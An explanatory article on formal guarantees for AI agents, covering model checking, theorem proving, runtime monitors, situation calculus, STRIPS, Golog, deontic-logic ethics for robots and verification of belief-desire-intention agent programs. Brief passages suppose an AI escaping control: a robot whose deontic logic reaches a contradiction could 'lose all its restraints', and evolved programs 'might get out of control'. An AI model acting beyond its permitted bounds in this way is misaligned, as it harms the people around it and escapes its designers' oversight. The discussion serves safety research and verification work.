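# Formal Guarantees for AI Agents: Theorem Proving, Model Checking and Their Cost in Richness of Behaviour

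## What a formal guarantee about an agent says

Formal guarantees for AI agents are mathematical proofs about what an agent can and cannot do. An agent here is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, such as a warehouse robot or a program that edits files for a user. Developers mostly gain confidence in such systems by testing, which covers the runs somebody thought to try, whereas a formal guarantee covers every run that a mathematical description of the system permits.

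Formal guarantees about agents grew out of two lines of work. From the late 1950s, AI researchers tried to build agents that choose their actions by logical deduction. Meanwhile, computer scientists wanted proofs that programs do what their programmers intended. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed reasoning about running programs in a logic of time, and defined "system" broadly enough to include programs that control robots. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), a Turing Award lecture, describes methods developed from 1981 onwards by which a computer automatically searches all the possible behaviours of a system. A long-standing argument holds that an agent must give up richness of behaviour to get guarantees of this kind. Judging that argument requires knowing exactly what such a guarantee covers.

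### A robot, a corridor and a light

Suppose a robot carries goods between a depot and a shelf, through a corridor that people also use. At any moment the robot is in the depot, in the corridor or at the shelf. A person is either in the corridor or not, and a warning light is either on or off. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, each called a *state*.

Four rules govern the moves between states: only one party moves at a time; the robot enters the corridor only when the corridor is empty; the light turns on when the robot enters and off when it leaves; and nobody enters while the light is on. At the start, the robot is in the depot, the corridor is empty and the light is off. The states, the permitted moves and the starting state together form a *system model*. Pnueli used the same ingredients. A state may have several possible successors, so the model has to include the possibility that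 the person walks in but need not predict whether they will.

Following the moves from the start leads to five states and no others:

| State | Robot | Person | Light | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | depot | outside | off | 2, 3 |
| 2 | depot | in corridor | off | 1 |
| 3 | corridor | outside | on | 1, 4 |
| 4 | shelf | outside | off | 3, 5 |
| 5 | shelf | in corridor | off | 4 |

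An *invariant* is a condition that holds in every reachable state. "The robot and the person are never in the corridor together" is an invariant of this model. Two of the twelve states break the condition, one with the light on and one with it off, and no sequence of moves leads to either.

If people can ignore the light, the invariant can fail in two moves without any change to the robot's program. From state 1, the robot enters the empty corridor and the light comes on, and then the person walks in. The guarantee covers the robot together with people who respect the warning light, so it holds only as far as real people resemble those in the model. As Joost-Pieter Katoen wrote in the lecture slides *Quest for correctness*, verification of this sort "is only as good as the model of the system".

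In his part of the lecture by Clarke and colleagues, Sifakis called for a checkable relation between model and system, so that whatever is true of the model is also true of the system. He thought exact models were fairly easy to produce for computer hardware and harder for software. In 2009 he wrote that nobody knew how to build comparably detailed models of software and hardware working together. A robot among people is even harder to model.

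One response is to guarantee only what an agent chooses given its beliefs, and not the effects of those choices. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) take this approach in *Verifying autonomous systems*, on the grounds that a precise model of the real world is out of reach. In the corridor, we can verify that the robot never enters when it believes a person is there without assuming anything about its sensors, but to verify that it never enters when a person is actually there, we have to assume the sensors are right. In one of their own examples, a rescue robot searches a disaster area, and they could verify that whenever it believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. By also assuming that its sensors detect people accurately and its motors work, they get the stronger result that it finds the survivor or the area really is empty. The stronger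 guarantee is worth having, but its assumptions need separate support, such as testing.

### Traces and specifications

A *trace* is one possible sequence of states as the system runs. In one trace of the corridor model, the robot shuttles back and forth for ever, giving the states 1, 3, 4, 3, 1 and so on. In another, the person keeps stepping in and out while the robot waits, giving 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat every trace as infinite (a program that stops is taken to repeat its last state for ever) and define a property as a set of traces. A *specification* is a statement in a formal language that defines one such set, the acceptable traces.

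The notation S ⊨ P, read "S satisfies P", means that every trace of the system model S belongs to the set P. A formal guarantee is a proof of S ⊨ P. The definition doesn't involve probabilities, so a single trace outside P makes S ⊨ P false, however unlikely that trace is.

Specifications about behaviour over time usually use a *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" (often written G) and "eventually" (F) to ordinary logic. The corridor invariant becomes G ¬(robot in corridor ∧ person in corridor), which means that the robot and a person are never in the corridor at the same time. "F robot at shelf" means that the robot gets to the shelf sooner or later. The operators can also be nested, as in "Always, if the robot is in the depot, then eventually it is at the shelf". This has the same form as Pnueli's requirement on an operating system, that every request eventually gets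 a response.

The two operators correspond roughly to two kinds of property. A *safety property* rules out something bad, and a *liveness property* requires something good. Alpern and Schneider defined both exactly. P is a safety property if every trace σ ∉ P has a finite beginning α that no continuation can repair, meaning that αβ ∉ P for every continuation β. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β with αβ ∈ P. Their first example of safety is that two programs must never be in a critical section of code at the same time. The corridor invariant has the same form, with the robot and the person in place of the programs. Once the two have met in the corridor, nothing that happens afterwards undoes it. Reaching the shelf eventually is a liveness property, because a robot that has waited in the depot for a year may still reach the shelf tomorrow.

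The corridor model satisfies the safety property but fails the liveness property. The trace 1, 2, 1, 2 never reaches the shelf, and neither does 1, 3, 1, 3, in which the robot turns back every time. Guaranteeing arrival requires also assuming that the robot does not turn back and that, if it repeatedly finds the corridor empty, it eventually gets its turn. Pnueli required something similar, called fair scheduling, for programs that share data. The model also implicitly assumes that the person always leaves eventually, because state 2 has only one successor.

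Safety properties alone are not enough because, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies all of them. Useful specifications therefore tend to combine safety and liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Some reasonable requirements cannot be checked one trace at a time. In the corridor model, for example, the robot *can* still get to the shelf from every reachable state, even though it may never do so. Clarke and colleagues express such claims in branching temporal logics, which have operators for "on some future" as well as "on all futures". Secrecy also cannot be checked on a single trace, because whether a stranger watching the robot could work out what is on order depends on how the robot would have moved under different orders.

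### Proving, checking and enforcing

*Theorem proving* derives a statement from axioms by rules of inference. Here the axioms are the rules of the corridor. The natural method, which Pnueli calls induction, is to show that the invariant holds at the start and that every permitted move preserves it. This fails for the invariant as it stands. If the robot is alone in the corridor with the light off, the invariant holds, but the person may enter because the light is off, and that breaks it. This state never occurs, but the proof has not established that. The induction works if we strengthen the invariant by adding the clause "whenever the robot is in the corridor, the light is on". The robot enters only an empty corridor, and its entry turns the light on. Neither party's exit can cause a meeting. The person enters only when the light is off, which by the new clause means that the robot is somewhere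 else. Pnueli noted that one usually has to generalise the property like this before the induction works, and finding the right clause is the part that takes ingenuity. The advantage is that the proof never lists the states, so it would work equally well for a corridor with a thousand shelves.

*Model checking* automatically decides whether the system model satisfies the specification. A model checker would start at state 1, reach states 2 and 3, then 4 from 3 and 5 from 4, and stop when it found no new states. None of these states is bad, so the invariant holds, and nobody had to invent an extra clause to show it. Without the rule about the light, the same search reaches the bad state by having the robot enter and then the person. The model checker returns this path as a *counterexample*, and Clarke remarks that some people use model checkers only for this feature. For a liveness property,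 the search looks for a loop in which the good event never happens, such as 1, 2, 1, 2. Fisher and Dennis's *Verifiable Autonomy* describes a standard method, which builds one automaton (a small abstract machine) for the system's behaviours and another for the behaviours that violate the requirement, then searches for a behaviour that both accept. If there is none, the requirement holds.

In *runtime enforcement*, a monitor between the robot's program and its motors checks each proposed action while the robot is running and blocks any that would break a rule. If the program proposes to enter an occupied corridor, the motors never get the command. This makes one rule of the system model true whatever is inside the program, provided that the monitor works and no command can bypass it. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that monitors that work by stopping a forbidden step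 can enforce only safety properties. A theorem prover can reason about all possible executions, but a monitor can use only the steps taken so far and the one about to happen. It therefore can't enforce a requirement that the robot eventually reach the shelf, because at no step has the robot definitely failed to do so.

A monitor cannot even enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource, which a monitor cannot enforce because it cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) adds this limit to the theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. A monitor on the robot can only observe the person entering the corridor. If people ignore the light, it cannot keep the two apart, since the robot may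 legitimately enter an empty corridor and the person may follow. Permanently barring the robot from the corridor would work, but it would also block harmless trips. The paper requires a monitor to stop every violating trace and leave every compliant one alone, and no monitor on this robot can do both.

### When the proof itself is in question

A verification method is *sound* if everything it certifies is true, and *complete* if it can certify every truth within its scope. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a tool that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. On a model as small as the corridor, exhaustive search is both sound and complete. Bounded model checking, a common shortcut, looks only for counterexamples up to a chosen length and can miss longer ones. If the rule about the light were removed, for example, a search limited to one move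 would find nothing wrong.

Soundness can fail in practice. In July 2026, a bug in the proof checker Lean caused it to accept a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the same flaw to make Lean accept a proof that 0 = 1. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), the exploit requires a deliberately malicious program, so honest proofs were at little risk, and the developers fixed the bug within days.

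A more common problem is a correct proof that covers less than people suppose. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression software, and proved that for any data under a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed version returns the original. The 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent tried to break the code by running it on more than 105 million machine-generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified part, but it found two bugs elsewhere. The first was in the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs, and it let a 156-byte file that declared an enormous size crash the program. The second was a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on and which the proofs assumed was correct. The proofs held up, which is good evidence for the method. The failures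 came from a missing specification and a false assumption, and the corridor guarantee would fail in the same ways.

### State explosion

Suppose the engineers want their twelve-state model to record ten more yes/no facts, such as whether the battery is low, whether a parcel is on board and whether the depot door is locked. Each fact doubles the number of states, so the model now has 12 × 2¹⁰ = 12,288. Ten more facts bring the total to about 12.6 million. This growth is called *state explosion*. It also happens when engineers add components, because n components with m states each can have up to mⁿ states together. Ten robots with three possible locations each have 59,049 combinations, even without any people or lights in the model.

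Clarke spent 28 years on the problem. By the lecture's estimate, listing states one by one is adequate up to about a million, and the corridor model exceeds that with its seventeenth extra fact. In 1987 Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student, realized that a compact formula could represent a huge set of states. That took model checking past 10²⁰ states, and later refinements took it past 10¹²⁰, which corresponds to only about 400 independent yes/no facts. The technique reached that scale by exploiting regularities in the structure of circuits and communication protocols.

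The other remedy is to leave out detail. If the ten extra facts never affect who may enter the corridor, the engineers can delete them and search twelve states again. A theorem by Clarke, Orna Grumberg and David Long justifies this step. If the smaller model keeps every move of the larger one, any specification that holds on all traces of the smaller model also holds on all traces of the larger. However, a specification can fail in the smaller model and still hold in the larger one. Suppose the engineers also delete the light, leaving six states. The smaller model must now let the person enter while the robot is in the corridor, because the full model lets the person enter when the light is off. The search then reports a collision that is impossible in the full model, where the light is on whenever the robot is in the corridor. Model checkers can automate this cycle. They test each counterexample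 against the full model and, if it is spurious, restore enough of the missing detail to exclude it, in this case the light.

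## Agents that choose actions by proving theorems

*Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958) made the first proposal for an agent that deduces what to do, called the advice taker. Users would improve its behaviour by telling it facts in a formal language, and would need to know little about how the program worked inside. In McCarthy's example, he is sitting at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The program has sixteen premises, including facts about where things are (the car is at home, and home and the airport are in the same county), rules about what is possible (one can walk around the home and drive around the county), and the goal. The last premise is that if a sequence of actions would achieve the goal, the program should do the first of them. The program derives the sentence do(go(desk, car, walking)) in eight deductions, and it acts on any sentence of this form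 that it derives.

Each action therefore has a derivation that a designer can inspect. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, compared this approach with evolving intelligent programs by simulated natural selection. They thought evolution might succeed but would be dangerous, because a program whose designer did not understand its intelligence "might get out of control".

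### Situations, fluents and actions

The advice taker's premises do not specify when they are true. "I am at my desk" becomes false once the walk begins, but ordinary logic has no way to withdraw it. The *situation calculus*, which McCarthy introduced in 1963 and developed with Hayes, deals with this by attaching every fact that can change, such as whether it is raining, to a *situation*, the complete state of the universe at one instant. Such a fact is called a *fluent*. Nobody could describe a situation completely, so the axioms give only some facts about each. The term result(a, s) stands for the situation that follows if the robot does action a in situation s.

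Take the corridor robot again. Let At(x, s) mean that the robot is at x in situation s, and Empty(s) that no person is in the corridor. S₀ is the starting situation. The robot has two actions: *enter* takes it from the depot into the corridor, and *dock* takes it from the corridor to the shelf. Three axioms describe all this:

1. At(depot, S₀) ∧ Empty(S₀)
2. ∀s [At(depot, s) ∧ Empty(s) → At(corridor, result(enter, s))]
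3. ∀s [At(corridor, s) → At(shelf, result(dock, s))]

In axioms 2 and 3, the action's precondition comes before the arrow and its effect comes after. Later versions of the calculus have separate precondition axioms, which specify when each action is possible.

### Reading a plan off a proof

*Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) describes a working planner built from axioms like these at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), using a program called QA3. The user asks whether there is a situation in which the robot is at the shelf, written ∃s At(shelf, s). The proof has to construct that situation, because a bare "yes" would not help the robot.

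QA3 used resolution, a method of proof that supposes the opposite of what one wants to show and derives a contradiction. Green added a placeholder to the supposition, which records the situation under construction. On the corridor axioms the proof runs as follows:

| Step | What can hold in no situation s, if the goal is unreachable | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose the opposite | At(shelf, s) | s |
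| Use axiom 3 | At(corridor, s) | result(dock, s) |
| Use axiom 2 | At(depot, s) ∧ Empty(s) | result(dock, result(enter, s)) |
| Use axiom 1 | contradiction, because this does hold in S₀ | result(dock, result(enter, S₀)) |

The last entry, read from the inside out, gives the plan, which is to enter and then dock. This proof works backwards from the goal. Another strategy might fill in the steps in a different order, but Green had proved that the answers are correct with any strategy.

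The method also handles some kinds of incomplete knowledge. In one of Green's examples, action i takes a machine from a to either b or c, but nobody knows which. Action j leads from b to the goal, and action k leads there from c. The simplest proof gives the answer "i then j, or i then k", which is true but doesn't specify which sequence to carry out. When Green added axioms for testing the machine's location and branching on the result, the answer became a small program: do i, check the location, then do j if at b and k otherwise.

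### The parcel and the frame problem

Now suppose the robot starts with a parcel, so that Holding(S₀) is true, and the user asks for a situation in which it is at the shelf and still holds the parcel. The proof goes through the same steps and arrives at Holding(result(dock, result(enter, S₀))). No axiom applies to this formula, so the proof fails. This failure is logically correct, because the axioms describe only how moving changes the robot's position. They are consistent with a world in which the robot drops every parcel it holds when it moves.

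The obvious repair is to add *frame axioms*, which state what an action leaves unchanged. The proof succeeds once we add Holding(s) → Holding(result(enter, s)) and the corresponding axiom for dock. McCarthy and Hayes ran into the same difficulty with a plan to look up someone's number and telephone them. They couldn't prove that the caller would still have the telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person would still be at home. They added hypotheses that they admitted were ad hoc, and observed that n actions and m fluents might need mn such conditions. They named this the *frame problem*. Brachman and Levesque (2005) estimate that a designer needs roughly two facts for every pairing of an action with a fluent, so ten actions and twenty fluents would need about 400.

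Green noted that frame axioms also slow the search when a possible plan depends on many conditions, because the prover must use the axioms to prove every condition again after each step. The axioms can be false too. Green gave SRI's robot an axiom stating that pushing one object leaves all the others where they are, then pointed out that the pushed object might hit something.

In 1991 Raymond Reiter published the repair that is now standard in the situation calculus. Instead of listing what each action leaves alone, a *successor state axiom* lists everything that can change one fluent. For the parcel, and for any action a that is possible in s, it is:

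Holding(result(a, s)) ↔ a = pickup ∨ (Holding(s) ∧ a ≠ putdown)

So the robot holds the parcel after an action if and only if the action was picking it up, or the robot already held it and the action was not putting it down. Because enter, dock and putdown are different actions, the robot still holds the parcel after entering and again after docking, which completes the proof. The designer now needs one axiom per fluent, and adding an action unrelated to parcels does not change the parcel axiom. Andrew Haas had proposed something similar in 1987. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* illustrates his approach with the rule that if a robot stops holding an object, it must have put it down.

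Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, credits successor state axioms with solving the representational side of the frame problem but not the inferential side. The axioms are short, but a prover still has to carry each fact forward through each action. The words "only if" in the parcel axiom also exclude every cause of losing the parcel except putting it down, so the axiom is false if a passer-by can take the parcel or a bump can dislodge it. McCarthy and Hayes had already seen that a list of such exceptions could get very long. In their example, a telephone call could fail because somebody had torn out the page or inked over the number, or because the phone system was out of order, and they could always think of more reasons. They suggested an operator meaning "normally", but warned that their ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless".

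### STRIPS and Shakey

This mattered in practice at SRI, where researchers worked from about 1966 to 1972 on Shakey, a wheeled cart with a television camera, a range-finder and bumpers. It had no arms, so it could move things only by pushing them. It drove around a few rooms containing large blocks and wedges. A typical task was to push a block off a platform, which required first pushing a ramp into place. Raphael (1970), in *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems*, reviewed the approaches that researchers were pursuing and said that he had no solution.

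STRIPS, the planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of SRI published in 1971, avoids the problem by handling change outside the logic. It represents a state as a collection of facts and an action as three lists: the facts it requires, the facts it deletes and the facts it adds. Entering the corridor requires At(depot) and Empty, deletes At(depot) and adds At(corridor). Holding isn't on the delete list, so it stays in the collection without any proof. The original program still used a theorem prover, but only for questions about a single state, such as whether an action's requirements held there. An ordinary search program put the actions in sequence.

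This approach gave up expressive power. In the basic planning language that grew out of STRIPS, the starting state must be fully known, because the planner treats any fact not listed as false. A user can't state that the parcel is either in the depot or on the shelf. Every action also has one definite result, so the language can't describe Green's action that leads to b or c. Nor can an action's effects depend on circumstances, as when dropping an object breaks it only if it is fragile. Even with these restrictions, deciding whether a plan exists is very hard in the worst case.

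Fikes and Nilsson timed STRIPS on three small problems, including turning on a light switch and pushing three boxes together. STRIPS took roughly one to two minutes to find each plan of about four actions, and it spent most of that time proving theorems. These times exclude the robot's driving and looking. The computer dated from around 1970, so modern hardware would eliminate most of the delay for problems of that size.

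### Golog

A designer can also keep the logic and reduce the amount of planning. For robots in changing and partly unknown surroundings, constructing plans from scratch may demand too much computation in all but simple settings (De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2000). *Golog* (Levesque, Reiter and colleagues, 1997) introduced a programming language of the same name, in which the programmer supplies part of the plan. The program's steps are actions from the situation calculus, and the programmer may leave some choices open. Before the robot acts, the Golog interpreter uses the axioms to work out what would be true after each step, and searches for choices that let the program run to its end.

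*Golog & ConGolog* (Lespérance, 2024) gives the example program (a | b); c; P?, which means "do a or b, then do c, then check that P is true". Suppose that P is true at the start and that only a makes it false. If the interpreter tries a first, the check fails, so it goes back and tries b, which works. The robot then does b and c. Another program clears a table by repeatedly choosing a block and putting it away until none are left. The robot can put a block away only when nothing is on top of it. The programmer doesn't specify the order, so the interpreter finds one that works.

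Golog brings back what STRIPS left out, including effects that depend on circumstances and general statements about all objects. The programmer decides how much searching remains, from Green's kind of planning when every choice is left open to something like running an ordinary program when none is. For the corridor robot, "deliver all the parcels on order, in whatever sequence works" would be a sensible middle course, but the robot would then only deliver parcels, even if some other course of action would also satisfy its users.

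### Proving that an action is permitted

A plan can reach its goal by unacceptable means. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that robots perform only actions they can prove permissible under an ethical code chosen by people. The code must be written in a *deontic logic*, which adds operators for obligation and permission to ordinary logic. Their logic can express both "robot 1 ought to see to it that P" and "robot 1 sees to it that P".

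Their worked case has two robots on night duty in an intensive care unit. Robot 1 looks after a patient who is on life support but expected to recover. Robot 2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a very expensive drug. Robot 1 could end life support without authorization, to provide organs for five people on waiting lists, and robot 2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money. The best outcome is that neither does so. Bringsjord and colleagues consider four candidate codes and ask of each whether the best outcome provably follows:

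| Code | Obligations | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|
| J | Robot 1 ought to end life support | No |
| O | Robot 2 ought not to delay the drug | No |
| J* | As J, and robot 2 ought to delay the drug | No |
| O* | As O, and robot 1 ought not to end life support | Yes |

Code O contains nothing objectionable, but it doesn't guarantee the best outcome because it places no obligation on robot 1. Checking the code in advance exposes this gap before anyone gets hurt. The proof for O* also assumes that the robots fulfil their obligations, so it shows that the code is adequate for these two actions only if the robots obey it. The engineers have to ensure that they do. The proof doesn't cover the robots' sensors either, so it would not prevent harm if robot 1 mistook a life-support switch for a lamp.

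If the automated reasoning is inconclusive, the robots are to stop and consult people. Stopping is a reasonable default for a robot in a corridor, but a robot in intensive care may do harm by pausing before it gives a drug.

Bringsjord and colleagues also describe a more basic difficulty, a puzzle from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Suppose that Jones ought to perform a life-saving operation, and that it ought to be the case that if he performs it, he tells the patient he will. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. He doesn't perform it. These statements are consistent, and situations like this probably occur. Yet in standard deontic logic the first two statements imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that he ought not to. An axiom of the logic rules out such conflicts, so the four statements together produce a contradiction.

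This is a practical problem for an agent that acts only on proofs, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including the statement that any given action is permissible. If a human colleague neglected a duty, a robot reasoning in this logic could therefore lose all its restraints. Some deontic logics handle such cases, and in 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues were working on mechanizing them. They accepted that their method is useless where people cannot formulate an ethical code, and recommended against building robots for life-or-death situations in which nobody can express the governing principles in clear language.

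### What the proof guarantees

If the axioms are true and the prover is sound, carrying out the plan from the starting situation achieves the goal. This guarantee covers every world in which the axioms hold, however much those worlds differ in details the axioms leave out. It covers only this plan from this starting situation, so the agent needs a new proof for the next plan. Green used the same method to write software. Given axioms for part of the programming language Lisp and a definition of when two numbers are in order, QA3 constructed a program that sorts a pair of numbers. Green said that programs written this way "have no errors". That is true relative to the definition, so if someone defines "sorted" wrongly, the program will sort wrongly.

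The agent is not guaranteed to find a plan. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is provable. Resolution is complete for refutation (Keller, 2013, *Resolution Theorem Proving*), so a systematic search will eventually find a proof if there is one. If there isn't, the search may never end, and someone waiting for the answer can't tell whether to wait longer. Green's program could therefore answer "yes" or "no", or report that it had found no proof when it hit a limit on time or memory.

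Suppose the robot in the corridor can also drive back to the depot, and someone asks it to bring a second parcel when only one exists. A prover may keep trying longer and longer sequences of trips without ever stopping. A model checker would soon find that the request is impossible, because the corridor has only a few states. The prover's search can be endless because its language can also describe worlds with infinitely many states.

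In practice, the search can fail on problems well within its theoretical limits. Green tested QA3 on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With a well-chosen set of 13 axioms, QA3 solved the three-disc version easily. It generated 98 intermediate formulas and kept 25, of which 12 were unnecessary. The four-disc version could be much harder. Several people had written other axioms for the same puzzle, and many of those led to no solution. Whether an agent acts can therefore depend on which axioms it is given, even when the alternatives are equally true.

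McCarthy and Hayes described a "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me", that doesn't search for plans or proofs. A person presents the steps of a proof, and the program checks them and acts once the proof establishes that it should. Checking a finished proof always terminates, so the program can't deliberate indefinitely. However, a person has to find the proof, and the conclusion still depends on the axioms.

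### Brooks's objection and situated automata

In a series of papers from 1986 onwards, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that robots should not work this way. A robot like Shakey senses its surroundings, updates a symbolic model, uses the model to plan, and then acts. Brooks thought this too slow for a world that changes while the robot is planning, and too brittle for one that doesn't match the model. Shakey could work this way because its engineers had prepared its rooms carefully and almost nothing in them moved by itself. Brooks's own robots had no central model and relied on continual sensing instead. They ran several simple control layers at once, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, and higher ones made it wander or head for distant places.

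The corridor plan can fail in both ways. It relies on Empty(S₀), and if the prover takes a minute to find the plan, a person may have walked in by then. The proof is still valid, but it concerns a situation that no longer exists. Somebody may also have left a ladder in the corridor, which no axiom covers. Green anticipated part of this in 1969. He called all descriptions of the real world approximations at best, and expected that a pushed object would slip and end up somewhere unpredicted. He proposed feedback, in which the robot pushes the object, backs away, looks, compares the result with the prediction, and makes a new plan if they differ. Feedback makes the robot less brittle, but every correction takes more planning time, which worsens the speed problem.

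Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, also at SRI, found a way to keep the proofs without the delay. In their theory of *situated automata*, developed in the mid-1980s, the designer does the logical reasoning before the robot is switched on. The robot contains only a circuit, with no sentences and no prover. The theory rests on a definition of information: a machine's internal state carries the information φ if φ is true of the surroundings whenever the machine is in that state.

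A single bit in the corridor robot illustrates this. The circuit sets the bit to 1 when the robot enters a corridor that its sensor shows to be empty, and to 0 when the robot leaves. If the sensor is accurate and people respect the warning light, the designer can prove by induction that no person is in the corridor whenever the bit is 1. The bit therefore carries that information even if the robot's sensor faces forwards and can't detect what is behind it. A second rule, "drive at full speed if the bit is 1", is then safe, and a few logic gates can apply it in a fraction of a microsecond. Kaelbling also wrote Gapps, a compiler that takes goals and rules for breaking them down, and produces a circuit that selects an action within a fixed time.

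This answers Brooks's objection about speed, at least for tasks the designer can foresee, but not his objection about brittleness. If a visitor ignores the light, the bit stays at 1 and the robot drives on at full speed. A designer could add a layer like those Brooks built, which stops the robot whenever something is close in front of it, and this would help with both the ladder and the visitor. The compiled robot also lacks the quality McCarthy wanted most in the advice taker, that a user could improve its behaviour just by telling it something new. If the warehouse starts to stock glass, somebody has to revise the specification and compile a new circuit.

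## Agents whose programs can be model-checked

A planner like Green's needs a proof that holds in every world its axioms allow. In *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving: A Manifesto*, Halpern and Vardi (1991) argued for starting from one given model and checking what is true in it. For the corridor robot, a program would search the five reachable states to see whether the robot can reach the shelf, so the designer would not have to prove this from the axioms.

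Bordini, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* that model checking is fully automatic given a formal model and a property to check. Unlike Green's prover, it always ends, either confirming the property or producing a counterexample. But somebody has to supply a model with few enough states to search. For an agent, the obvious candidate is its own program, provided that the programming language keeps the number of states finite.

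### Beliefs, goals and plans

Most work on checkable agents uses *BDI* languages, in which a programmer describes an agent through its beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the facts the agent has stored about itself and its surroundings. Desires are its goals, and intentions are the goals it is now pursuing, along with the plans it has chosen to achieve them. Webster, Cameron and colleagues stress in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* that these words are metaphors. The terms are useful because an engineer can look up which belief and goal led to an action.

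Many of these languages descend from AgentSpeak, which Anand Rao introduced in 1996. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, use it to program two cleaning robots on a grid of 25 squares. Robot r1 looks for garbage and carries it to robot r2, which burns it. One of r1's nine plans is:

```
+garbage(r1) : checking(slots)
    <- !stop(check); !take(garb,r2); !continue(check).
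```

The part before the colon is the trigger, which occurs when r1 comes to believe that there is garbage on its square. The context follows the colon and is a condition that r1's beliefs must meet, in this case that it is checking squares. The rest is the body, which gives r1 three goals to achieve in order: stop checking, take the garbage to r2 and continue checking. Each goal has its own plans. To pick up garbage, for instance, r1 tries to grab it and then adopts the same goal again, so it keeps trying until the garbage is no longer on the square.

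The agent runs by repeating a *reasoning cycle*:

1. Read a message from another agent, if there is one.
2. Update the beliefs to match what the sensors report. Every belief gained or lost becomes an event, and so does every new goal.
3. Take the oldest event and find the first plan whose trigger matches it and whose context holds. Add that plan to the intentions, or drop the event if no plan fits.
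4. Take the next intention in rotation and carry out one step of it.

Because r1 senses between steps, it can react to a change halfway through a delivery without having to prove anything new. But it only chooses among nine plans that a programmer wrote, so its repertoire is narrower than a planner's even before anyone tries to verify it.

### Making the state space finite

An AgentSpeak program can have infinitely many states, so a search of them might never end. The original language, AgentSpeak(L), allows nested terms, so a robot could record its history as after(move, start), then after(move, after(move, start)), and so on, adding a new belief with every move. An agent's queues of events and messages can also grow without limit.

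Bordini and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version, AgentSpeak(F):

| AgentSpeak(L) | AgentSpeak(F) |
|---|---|
| Beliefs may contain nested terms | Beliefs contain only simple terms, such as names and numbers |
| Beliefs, events, plans in progress and messages may pile up | The user sets a maximum for each |
| A goal may return a value by filling in a blank variable | The plan must store the value as a belief and look it up |

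The first two changes help keep the program finite. The third comes from the translation tool, and Bordini and colleagues expected a preprocessor to work around it. Programs can still use arithmetic, but users who make a robot count upwards have to ensure that the counting stops.

This is an openly stated trade of expressiveness for checkability. Any real robot has limited memory, so a cap of, say, fifty pending events is a minor restriction. If an agent exceeds a cap during the search, the checker stops with an error, so the overflow can't produce a false guarantee. Losing nested terms is more serious because it limits what the robot can represent. It can't hold an ordered delivery list of arbitrary length as a single belief, so it needs a separate numbered belief for each parcel, up to the maximum.

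Bordini and colleagues checked six specifications of the cleaning robots, with the garbage placed at random. They assumed that r1's arm never misses more than twice. Without that assumption, there would be a trace in which the arm misses forever and r1 never delivers anything.

Five of the six specifications held. The one that failed was that whenever r1 believes there is garbage on its square, there will eventually be garbage on r2's square. It had seemed valid, but its writers had not foreseen one situation. Suppose r1 puts the last piece down on r2's square, and r2 burns it before r1 has updated its beliefs. For a moment, r1 believes there is garbage on its square when there is none, and no more will ever arrive. The robots are behaving sensibly, and the mistake is in the specification. Earlier versions of the program had real faults. In one, a plan lacked its context, so r1 reacted to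 other garbage it passed while already making a delivery.

### Running the program through every branch

For these experiments, Bordini and colleagues translated AgentSpeak(F) automatically into the input language of Spin, an established model checker, and also into Java. Every further agent language would have needed its own translator, which is tedious to write and easy to get wrong. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, describe a more general route:

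1. An engineer writes an interpreter for the agent language in Java. A toolkit called the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) supplies belief stores, plans, intentions and the common steps of a reasoning cycle. The interpreter for one language, GOAL, took about two weeks.
2. The interpreter runs the agent's program inside AJPF, a modified version of Java PathFinder, which is a model checker for Java programs. Wherever the run could continue in more than one way, because either of two agents could act next or a sensor could report either of two things, AJPF follows one branch and later returns to try the other. It also turns back whenever it reaches a state it has already seen.
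3. At the end of each reasoning cycle, AJPF updates an automaton that represents violations of the specification.
4. If a branch leads to a violation, AJPF returns that branch as a counterexample.

The specifications combine temporal operators with statements about the agent's own data:

| Statement | When it is true |
|---|---|
| Agent *a* believes *f* | *f* follows from the beliefs that *a* has stored |
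| *a* has goal *f* | *f* is among the goals of *a* |
| *a* intends *f* | *f* is a goal of *a*, and *a* has chosen a plan for it |
| *a* does *f* | The last action to change the surroundings was *a* doing *f* |
| *f* is perceptible | *f* holds in the modelled surroundings |

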